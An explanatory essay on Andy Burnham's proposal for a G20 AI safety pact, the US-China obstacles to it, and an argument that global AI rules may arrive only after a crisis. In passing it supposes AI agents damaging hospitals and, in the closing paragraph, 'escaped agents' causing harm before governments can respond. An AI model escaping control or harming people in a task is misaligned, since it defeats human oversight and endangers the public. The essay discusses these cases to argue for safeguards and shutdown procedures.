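Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on an AI pact when Britain hosts its summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four proposed safeguards:

- People stay in control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong.
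- Developers disclose risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
- The public benefits from AI, for instance through science and medicine.

Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. IBTimes UK reports that the AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Countries could start using these standards without waiting for a pact.

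Krasodomski (2026) stresses in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs both American and Chinese support. Before the UN General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the call, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that China also wants the United Nations to have the central role, so the two powers could disagree about the forum as well as the rules. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, identifies pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as further obstacles.

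Incident reports and outside assessments may be the easiest parts of a pact for the United States to accept, because American developers already provide some of both. China might object to foreign experts but allow its own to make the assessments, if other countries could check their methods. A pact without either country would omit the producers of most notable AI models, but its members could still require incident reports from any developer that wanted to sell to them.

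### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only after a crisis. In their account, the United States and China put national advantage first, other countries fear losing access to AI, and regulators lack money and expertise. A disaster could change these incentives by making inaction worse for countries than agreement, but better summits would not.

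Crises have sometimes led governments to agree on new international rules. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, they adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. Governments cooperated less over COVID-19. It harmed every major country, but they argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and distrusted each other's experts.

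From such cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, all major powers suffer similar harm, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for cooperation already exist. Many AI accidents would not harm all major powers similarly. If American agents damaged Chinese hospitals, China would have a grievance and the United States would have a reason to deny responsibility. A crash across the world's financial markets would come closer to harming them all similarly, and central banks already have ways to work together.

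A few selected crises cannot show how often disasters lead to good rules, or how often countries agree on rules without a disaster. In 1967, for example, the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. Events since the Chatham House paper appeared in March 2026 also suggest that smaller shocks can prompt modest steps. After the July attack on Hugging Face, developers admitted more evaluators, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. These steps are consistent with the paper's argument, because Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited cooperation is possible and neither step binds a country to restrict its AI.

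Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance rather than wait for a disaster, with fixed core duties and separate parts that negotiators can match to the crisis. Waiting would be reckless if the first disaster could be too large to recover from. If public attention lasts six months and a treaty takes two years to write, the chance to adopt it will pass before the text is ready. Countries agreed on the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers phasing out certain refrigerants, more quickly because an American-led draft had already existed for years.

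Other recommendations include private contacts between officials, agreed limits on unacceptable risks, and legal powers for safety institutes to act in an emergency. Democratic oversight of these emergency powers matters because a government could use them to silence critics or favour its own companies. Procedures for shutting down dangerous models are probably more urgent than treaties, since escaped agents could do most of their damage before any government had time to sign a treaty.
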